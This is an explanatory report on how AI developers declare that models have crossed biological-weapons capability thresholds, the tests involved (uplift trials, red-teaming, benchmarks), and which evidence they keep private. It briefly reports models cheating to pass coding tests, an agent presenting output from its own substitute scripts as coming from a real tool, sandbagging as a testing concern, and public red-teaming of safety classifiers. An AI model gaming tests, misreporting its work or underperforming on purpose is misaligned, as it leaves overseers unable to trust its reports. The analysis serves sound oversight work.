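# Announcing that an AI model has reached a dangerous capability threshold while keeping the evidence private

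## What does it mean to say that a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that an AI developer defines in advance and at which it promises stronger protections. A typical threshold is the point at which a model could give real help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological weapons agent. Companies set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that also covers how they will test for the ability and what they will do if they find it. Since 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have announced several times that a new model has reached or may have reached a threshold. Each time they published part of the evidence and kept the rest private.

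Anthropic published its first framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* followed late that year and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve such documents, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Companies wrote them voluntarily, but lawmakers have begun to rely on them. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

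The texts also change often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and the latest revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. To understand what an announcement meant, readers need the version that was in force when it was made.

### The levels and what they trigger

All the frameworks require a developer to have certain safeguards in place if its model has a certain ability. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of a model. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, screening its inputs and outputs with smaller models called classifiers, monitoring accounts, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

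The level names are confusing because companies use them for different things. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of protections. ASL-2 is the baseline, with trained refusals and defences against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds defences meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, and its limits on use focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it was announcing which protections it had applied, and it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

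OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels by what a model can do. A High capability would make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and a Critical capability could open an unprecedented route. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI rates a model separately in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement, so a model can be High in one area and below the High threshold in the others.

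A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development as well. The 2025 framework does not set out the safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified them, and expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its model Astra had neared the Critical level in cybersecurity.

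Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattack, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also has a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google places an "alert threshold" below each Critical level to give warning before a model reaches that level. If a model reaches a Critical level, Google will not release it until staff have written a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

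These responses are not automatic. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as it admits the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Google also considers what other companies' models already make possible. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure only written commitments, and a company may behave better than its framework requires. Many of the low marks reflect topics that the frameworks omit or barely specify. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "may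 consider" and "as appropriate". Such vague wording makes it hard for an outsider to predict what a company will do when a model reaches a threshold, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

### How developers test for danger

Developers draw on three kinds of test, which differ mostly in cost and in how closely they resemble the real danger.

Automated benchmarks are the cheapest kind of test. The model answers a fixed set of questions or completes a fixed set of tasks, and a program grades the results. OpenAI runs these benchmarks on every model its framework covers and decides beforehand what score will suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. Its biology questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. The company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its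 highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps), to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or professional hackers try to get dangerous help from the model and judge its answers. They can notice things an automated grader misses, for example that an answer is correct but easy to find in a textbook, or that a plan would fail partway through. Their judgments are hard to compare, though, because two experts may disagree about how useful an answer is. OpenAI uses red-teaming as one of its "deep dives", slower studies that check whether the automated results mean what they seem to.

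The thresholds concern whether people do better with the model than without it, and a human uplift trial comes closest to measuring this. The organisers split volunteers at random into two groups and give both the same task, such as writing a plan for producing a dangerous agent. One group may use the model, and the other only ordinary resources. Experts grade the work without knowing who had help. Uplift is the difference the model makes, and developers often state it as a ratio of the two average scores.

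In an example with invented numbers, the group with the model scores 60% on average and the group without it scores 25%, so the uplift ratio is 60 ÷ 25 = 2.4.

A ratio like this is easy to misread. Scores of 6% and 2.5% also give 2.4, though both groups would have failed almost completely. With the comparison group at 25%, the ratio cannot exceed 4, because nobody can score more than 100%. The ratio also depends heavily on the comparison group's average. If that average had been 20%, the ratio would be 3, and at 30% it would be 2. In a trial with twelve people in each group, a single comparison participant scoring 85% instead of 25% would lower the ratio from 2.4 to 2.

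Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what "without the model" means. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google uses a world without generative AI. Volunteers in the comparison group who search the web today will come across AI-written answers, which probably raises their scores and makes the model look less dangerous than it would against either baseline.

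### Why "cannot rule out" became a trigger

Testers learn more from a model's failure than from its success. To guide a novice through making a weapon, a model must be able to answer questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. If it cannot do so even with its refusals removed and the best scaffolding, it cannot guide the novice. A model that succeeds has met only one of many necessary conditions, and testers still do not know whether a real person could obtain the materials, do the work by hand and escape notice. They cannot run the experiment that would settle the question, because it would require someone to make the weapon.

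A model that fails a test may still have the capability being tested. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since someone may later find a better way of prompting it. The company also worries about sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. A developer that wants to rule out a danger therefore needs the model to fall short of the threshold by a margin. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to stay at ASL-2 if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

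As models improve, that margin disappears. A model passes the easier tests one after another, until testers can no longer show that it is safe but still cannot show that it is dangerous. Anthropic described this problem in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Research automation is a different danger from weapons, but testers face the same kind of difficulty.

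A framework therefore needs a default for unclear cases. Anthropic's 2025 rule placed the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe. The stronger protections applied if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Google applies the same idea in one of its Tracked levels, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no separate category for a model that might have crossed a threshold. After testing, the possible next steps include finding that the model has crossed it, finding that it has not, and asking for deeper study. OpenAI does promise to start work on safeguards for a model that seems likely to cross one.

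Developers can therefore make two kinds of announcement. In a **precautionary declaration**, the developer says it will treat a model as having reached a threshold because it cannot rule that out. In an **affirmative declaration**, the developer says it believes the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI made one of each about the same model, Astra, within a month. On 7 August 2026, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

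An affirmative declaration is a claim about the model and is false if the model lacks the ability, whereas a precautionary declaration is mainly a claim about what the company knows. A precautionary declaration can therefore be honest even if the model later turns out to be harmless, and Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections from Claude Opus 4 if further tests supported doing so. The two best-known announcements of 2025, on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, were both precautionary, though people often describe them as findings that the models had crossed the threshold.

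### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates), which makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without its advice. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

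Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure the company carries out its policy. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming it. Stelling and colleagues could not tell who had the final say or a veto in most of the twelve frameworks they reviewed.

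OpenAI and Google both allow for outside experts to test a model or comment on the evidence, but neither has committed to getting an outsider's agreement. The people who declare whether a model has reached a threshold answer to the company that wants to sell it.

### Five layers of evidence

The more of the evidence the company shares, the more closely an outsider can check their judgment. The evidence comes in five layers, each allowing a closer check than the one above it. The invented uplift trial can illustrate each one.

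| Layer | Example from the invented trial | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | "The model may give novices meaningful help." | Trust the company or not |
| Summary scores | 60% with the model, 25% without, a ratio of 2.4 | See how large the effect is |
| Methods | Twelve people in each group, two days of work, web search for both, biologists as graders | Judge whether the comparison was fair |
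| Test items and transcripts | The task sheet, the grading key, the volunteers' plans and their chats with the model | Grade the work again and see whether the task resembles the real danger |
| Access to the model | A version with refusals removed, lent to the UK AI Security Institute | Run a new trial |

The summary scores and some of the methods usually appear in the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. If the developer shares test items, transcripts or model access with anyone, it shares them with an outside evaluator, such as the UK institute or METR, which either tests the model or reviews the developer's evidence.

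When critics complain that a company has "withheld" its evidence, they nearly always mean that it has published a summary and kept the details private. The companies said in advance that they would do this. Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to release key materials on its evaluations "with sensitive information removed". OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each area and its reasons for releasing a model, but reserves the right to redact or summarise them to protect safety or its intellectual property. Google aims to give the relevant government authorities more information if one of its models reaches a Critical level and poses a material risk to the public that Google has not mitigated. That information may include the design and results of its tests, in more detail than a system card provides.

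## What did Anthropic claim and publish when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released two models, Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It put Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before, and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. A version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that had taken effect eight days earlier required ASL-3 protections for any model that reached a threshold called CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic defined CBRN-3 as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". Its example of a basic background was an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

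Two reports that Anthropic published that month on the new safeguards, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), word the threshold differently from the policy. They define CBRN-3 as the ability to significantly assist such people in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" the weapons. On a literal reading, a model could meet this version by helping with any one of the three stages, whereas the policy requires help with both getting a weapon and using it. The difference doesn't seem to have affected the decision, but it makes "close to the threshold" less precise than it sounds.

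### The claim

Anthropic said in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the capability threshold. Its *System Card* (2025) states that the company could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and calls the new measures precautionary and provisional. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, thought the newest models might be capable of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons or engineer a pandemic. "Might be capable" and "cannot rule out" are logically close, but the TIME story would probably alarm readers more than the system card would.

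Anthropic based the decision partly on its policy's burden-of-proof rule. It was also free to use stronger protections than it was sure a model needed, and its announcement emphasized this. Anthropic says that after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous leading model, it decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before a model needed them and to start improving them in use.

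The published test results therefore had limited influence on the decision. More reassuring results would probably not have put Opus 4 at ASL-2 on launch day, because Anthropic had already chosen ASL-3. Once the tests failed to show that the model was clearly below the threshold, the policy also required ASL-3.

### The planning trial

The most direct evidence came from a human uplift trial. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* compared seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

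Anthropic recruited volunteers through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and put them in groups of eight to ten. Each volunteer had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed and its research tools switched on. Deloitte staff graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

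The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic gave each average a margin of 11 to 13 points. It reported uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

Anthropic concluded from its threat analysis that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out ASL-3.

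That caution looks reasonable because the groups were small. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the Opus 4 ratio would have been exactly 2.8. In a group of ten, one volunteer scoring zero instead of 25% would lower the average by that much.

The trial could not have reached the upper cut-off, a ratio of 5, because a control group averaging 25% caps the ratio at 4, as in the invented trial. Anthropic's alternative test for the same level of risk was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 points between the two averages, the trial could not have reached it either, since the largest possible gap was 75 points. The trial could have flagged significant additional risk only if the volunteers without Claude had averaged 20% or less.

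Every participant, with or without Claude, also made what Anthropic calls critical failures. This is the most reassuring result in the trial because it suggests that none of the plans would have worked as written. It is less reassuring given that the volunteers had only two days. Anthropic's safeguards report says the attackers it worries about most would need weeks or months and would ask the model dozens of questions. An attacker with that much time could fix mistakes.

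Anthropic calls written planning exercises much weaker than real attempts, since they leave out hands-on laboratory skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. It is unsure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift. Its best estimates come from a probabilistic model that it does not set out in the system card.

How much Opus 4 appears to improve on Sonnet 3.7 depends heavily on the grading. Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7 at its release and kept it at ASL-2, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Opus 4 system card lists Sonnet 3.7's uplift as 1.53, and Anthropic attributes the change to an updated Deloitte rubric. Opus 4 is a large jump from the revised figure, but the jump looks much smaller when measured from the original 2.1.

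### Red-teaming and automated tests

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the models, with and without their safeguards. They had no numerical pass mark and were asked to judge whether releasing the model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. For Opus 4 they noted "substantially increased risk" in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, while for Sonnet 4 they saw some improvement but not enough to matter. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers also said that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Anthropic does not identify these testers or describe the difference.

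The automated tests gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Result that would cause concern | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 80% (below 50% rules the threshold out) | 83%, best of five attempts | Lower |
| Long virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72%, with five attempts allowed | Lower |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average for experts | Above the line | Above the line |
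| 33 questions on biological weapons | Equal to or better than experts on 27 | 17 | 18 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade suppliers' safety screening | A workable design that passes several screening methods | Not achieved | Not achieved |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Lower on those three |

The two virology tasks come closest to the work an attacker would have to do. The model must plan a long process and write the laboratory protocols for it, and it succeeds only if every step is right. On the first task, Opus 4 scored above 80%, the level Anthropic had set as a sign that a model had reached the threshold. Counting the best of five attempts overstates how much the model would help a novice, who could not tell which attempt was the good one. But when a test is meant to rule out danger, it is better to overestimate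 the model than to underestimate it.

Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the same tasks, which put it in the middle range, where Anthropic said it would need further evidence. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 partly because the model had done less well in the planning trial. But the volunteers in that trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic says was probably less capable. The company planned further testing and did not expect the results to change its decision.

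The other tests showed little difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considers that test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand. Anthropic calls the virology test with images "saturated", since even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats the same test as one of the few that are not saturated, because models were still well short of a perfect score. It found that most published multiple-choice tests in this area had quickly stopped being useful as models approached full marks.

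The case for treating Opus 4 differently from Sonnet 3.7 therefore rests on the planning trial, the experts' impressions and the virology tasks, and the public cannot see the materials for any of them. LAB-Bench, which is public, did not settle the question.

### Ruling out ASL-4

Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it did rule out ASL-4. Its policy required the ASL-4 check before it released a model under ASL-3. The relevant threshold, CBRN-4, was the ability to substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" that already have expert teams, for example by designing new weapons. In March 2025 Anthropic had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below, so it was still working out what to test for.

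Anthropic used three sources of evidence in ruling out ASL-4. The first was a set of questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, so there was little sign of progress. Both scored well above the 10% or so that SecureBio expected from human experts, and Anthropic did not count this test as strong evidence. The second was a set of six computational biology tasks from the company Faculty. The models clearly fell short on four, but many answers to the other two scored above the lower limit. Some of those high scores came from looking up published results instead of working them out, which made the models look more capable than they were. The third was an assessment by a bioengineering expert, who questioned several versions of Opus 4 over two days and concluded that it was unlikely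 to give other experts a worrying amount of help.

This is weak support for the firmest claim in the announcement. The claim is still plausible, mostly because of the ASL-3 tests, since a model whose novice users all produced flawed plans would be unlikely to transform a state programme. The ASL-4 tests add only a little support.

### Public and private evidence

Sorted by the five layers of evidence, the disclosures on Opus 4 look like this.

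| Layer | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | ASL-3 not ruled out, ASL-4 ruled out | Nothing |
| Summary scores | Scores and pass marks for most biology tests | Some biology results that Anthropic considers sensitive, and all nuclear and radiological results |
| Methods | Group sizes, time limits, tools, recruiters and graders | Details of the threat models, and the model that turns test scores into estimates of real risk |
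| Test items and transcripts | LAB-Bench questions | The planning trial's grading rubric, the volunteers' plans, their chats with Claude and Deloitte's written report |
| Access to the model | The released version, with safeguards | Versions without safeguards, which selected partners tested |

Anthropic says it shared its complete assessment with the outside organisations that tested the model. They therefore know much more than the public, which can read their views only in Anthropic's paraphrase. The clearest example is Deloitte's report, the main expert judgment on Opus 4, which Anthropic summarises in three sentences.

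Anthropic used the unpublished threat models to choose the cut-offs of 2.8 and 5 in the planning trial, so an outsider can check that 2.53 is below 2.8 but not whether 2.8 was the right cut-off. Anthropic says it withheld the details to avoid making misuse more likely. Sensitive content also seems to be why the system card has no transcripts from the biology tests, since it does reproduce Opus 4's work on coding problems, including cases where the model cheated to pass a test.

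Anthropic tested many versions of each model during training and gave its decision-makers the scores that any version had achieved. The published scores come from the final model unless Anthropic says otherwise, so the decision-makers may have seen higher scores than those in the system card.

The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published tests are about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests and relied instead on analysis by the UK and US government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks and gave Anthropic only high-level results and guidance, not the detailed evidence.

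### The safeguards

Anthropic devoted about fifty pages to safeguards across its two ASL-3 reports, compared with sixteen pages on weapons tests in the system card. The first line of defence is a set of classifiers, which at launch covered only biological weapons. Anthropic backed them up with slower monitoring after the fact and paid up to $26,000 to people who reported ways to bypass them. It also hired firms to look for such methods on public forums and black markets. Vetted customers with a legitimate need could use Claude without some of the blocks.

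To protect the model's weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Staff now need a second person's approval to reach the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that a theft would take long enough to notice. Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard just before declaring that it had met it. Under a policy update that took effect eight days before the launch, the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, where previously it had excluded only those compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get help without safeguards by tricking the model than by stealing it, and it may be right.

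Anthropic is much more open about how it tested the classifiers than about the planning trial. It challenged members of the public to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they took about 50 hours on average. Anthropic published the average quality of the answers to each question alongside that of an unguarded model's answers. It also described some of what the graders looked for in answers to one question, but published nothing as detailed about the plans its volunteers wrote.

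The two sets of documents support the complaint that Anthropic described its safeguards more fully than the danger they address. They don't show that the safeguards in the released product work as well as those in the challenge. The released classifiers are smaller, and Anthropic tuned them to block fewer harmless questions, so they may be easier to bypass. In the safeguards report, which is a redacted version of an internal one, Anthropic concedes that the possibility of AI helping people to make and use such weapons is "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

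### From CBRN-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4, but it does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the model had passed CBRN-3. By November 2025 it was testing a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against CBRN-4 and determined that the model had not crossed that threshold, according to the *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025).

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its AI safety policy. According to the news article *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*, the company had hoped that thresholds would give the industry clear moments to act. In practice, it said, there was a "zone of ambiguity", in which models seemed to approach a threshold but nobody could say for certain whether they had crossed it. Opus 4 fits that description well.

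The rewritten policy drops CBRN-3. Its closest equivalent, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1, covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model meets this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Unlike CBRN-3, the new threshold omits nuclear and radiological weapons and includes a condition about catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to give models that meet it protections at least as strong as ASL-3, so ASL-3 is still the name of a set of safeguards.

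CB-2, the successor to CBRN-4, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic reworded it in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a note on a site that tracks companies' policies, the earlier text was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new threshold, a model must be able to substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists, of whom Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds. With such a model, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could design and use a new weapon without recruiting one of these specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it appears to make the threshold harder to reach, because a model could speed up an expert team a great deal without being able to replace its best scientist.

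The difference mattered within weeks. In its *Claude Fable 5* system card (2026), published in June, Anthropic treated the new model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not crossed CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Claude Mythos 5, covered by the same card, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. Under the 2025 wording of CBRN-4, which concerned substantial help to state programmes, that admission would have come close to declaring that the model had reached the threshold.

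Anthropic's standard wording for CB-1 is that it treats a model as having the capabilities. It treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and later used the same CB-1 wording and protections for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Like a precautionary declaration, this wording leaves open whether Anthropic believes the model has the capabilities. An unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed" by that model in April 2026, though the heading may be the summariser's own.

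The uncertainty and the reliance on evidence that outsiders cannot reproduce have now moved up to CB-2. MCNAIR, an outside group, examined the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2. Its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the conclusion depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since the Claude Opus 4.8 system card of 28 May.

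## What did OpenAI claim and publish when it rated ChatGPT agent "High" in biology?

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it rated High in biology and chemistry. ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on its own virtual computer. It belongs to the same family as o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released in April.

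OpenAI had been predicting a "High" rating in biology for months. According to its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found in April that o3 did not reach the threshold, but the company thought its models were "on the cusp" and would cross it soon. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) still placed o3 below the threshold and forecast that upcoming models would reach it. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected some of o3's successors to reach it.

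### The threshold and the claim

Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a model has High capability in this area if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. "Counterfactual" means compared with the tools of 2021.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives a looser version of the threshold, in which the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". This leaves out chemical weapons and the 2021 baseline. Another passage describes the threshold as helping novices both to acquire or create known biological threats and to deploy them, which is a harder test than the framework's.

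OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent met the threshold and was taking "a precautionary approach". Anthropic had said something slightly different about Opus 4, that it lacked the evidence to rule out the model having met the threshold. Taken literally, OpenAI's statement could describe a model that almost certainly met the threshold or one that probably didn't.

According to the card, ChatGPT agent was a small improvement on models that were already close to the threshold. OpenAI believed that several recent gains could together move a model past it, even if each looked minor. The Safety Advisory Group therefore recommended treating the release as High.

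### What the tests found

OpenAI ran four automated biology tests and compared ChatGPT agent with o3 and other earlier models.

| Test | Experts' scores | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the five stages of making a biological weapon | None given | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | 40% on average | Above the experts | Above the experts, but no higher than earlier models |
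| 108 questions on fixing faulty laboratory protocols | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Below both | Below both, but the highest of the models tested |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two | Between the two |

ChatGPT agent led only on the protocol questions, and the comparison there had changed since April. OpenAI reported then that o3 scored 43% with web access, one point above the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. By July, it had lowered o3's score after making a further effort to stop the model from finding the answers online.

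OpenAI calls this contamination, because a model that looks up an answer hasn't shown that it can solve the problem. Contamination matters less if the question is how much a model would help a novice, who doesn't care where an answer comes from. But people could search the web in 2021, so finding information counts as uplift only if the model does it better than the novice could with a search engine.

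Eight outside testers from SecureBio tried a version of ChatGPT agent without refusals. They found that it performed at about o3's level on most tasks and better on those that required it to find and combine several sources. They thought this gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be especially useful to a malicious actor.

The clearest numerical result came from ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs. If every question were equally hard, a model with o3's success rate would get four or more right about one time in twenty, so the gain is probably real. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours almost any other model in a comparison with o3.

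On SecureBio's virology questions, ChatGPT agent correctly answered the ones that o3 always got right and, like o3, failed the hard ones. The results on two further sets of questions were less clear. During testing, the product apparently switched from doing long research to replying after about 15 seconds of thought, which pushed its scores below o3's.

SecureBio also gave the agent practical tasks. The agent partly succeeded at a computer-based task that involved evading a control on access to pathogens, and it got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. In another task, it failed to install a protein-design tool, wrote its own substitute scripts and presented their output as if it came from the real tool. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same. Two virologists questioned the agent for about ten hours and found that it could handle background, experimental design and protocols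 in one conversation, with better citations than earlier models.

OpenAI separately asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the unrestricted version. They gave it an average success rating of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It was strongest at answering questions and weaker at taking actions, such as using biological design software.

The experts thought ChatGPT agent could give substantial uplift, particularly to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still lack practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could make a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a persistent, resourceful novice. Their assessment is probably the strongest evidence in the system card for a High rating, but much of the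 uplift it describes would go to people with more experience than the threshold requires.

OpenAI also tested whether the model reached the Critical level, which includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. Specialists from the company Signature Science designed the scenarios and rated none of the model's responses as Critical. The model summarised published work well but added little to the design of new weapons.

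### The trial with novices

The card reports a controlled trial, but among the tests of the safeguards. OpenAI first tried the method on experienced red-teamers with no biosafety background, then hired contractors trained in science or engineering subjects other than biology. Each participant spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent, then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with the agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. The quizzes asked for 10 to 15 long answers about producing either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin.

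| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | 1.13 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | 0.98 |

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's *d* of 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. The published margins imply a standard deviation of roughly 23 points on the abrin quiz and 27 on the anthrax quiz, so a *d* of 0.6 corresponds to gaps of about 14 and 16 points. The observed gaps were 5.8 points for abrin and −0.9 points for anthrax, or a *d* of about 0.26 and −0.03.

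OpenAI then tested whether the effect size (*d*) was larger than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. These values are so close to 1 that they are evidence against a large effect, not just a failure to find one. If the true *d* for abrin had been 0.6, a result as small as the observed one would have occurred only about 5% of the time.

A smaller benefit remains possible, since the margins of error for abrin allow anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. The quizzes also lasted an hour, whereas in OpenAI's own threat model an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months.

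A bigger limitation is that the participants used the product with early versions of its safeguards on. The High threshold in the framework concerns what the model could do without them, so this trial can't show whether ChatGPT agent met it. Anthropic had removed Claude's safeguards for its planning trial. OpenAI said in June that it was investing in studies of novices doing harmless laboratory tasks, but the July card includes none and reports no controlled trial of the unrestricted model.

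### Why ChatGPT agent and not o3?

It seems odd to rate one model High and not another with similar scores. OpenAI has not explained the different ratings in detail, but there are four plausible reasons for them.

The new tools are the most obvious explanation. SecureBio's results support it, since the agent did better where it could find and combine sources. The seven experts' ratings support it less well, because the experts found the agent weaker at using tools than at answering questions. OpenAI also doesn't mention the tools when it explains the rating, and o3 could already search the web.

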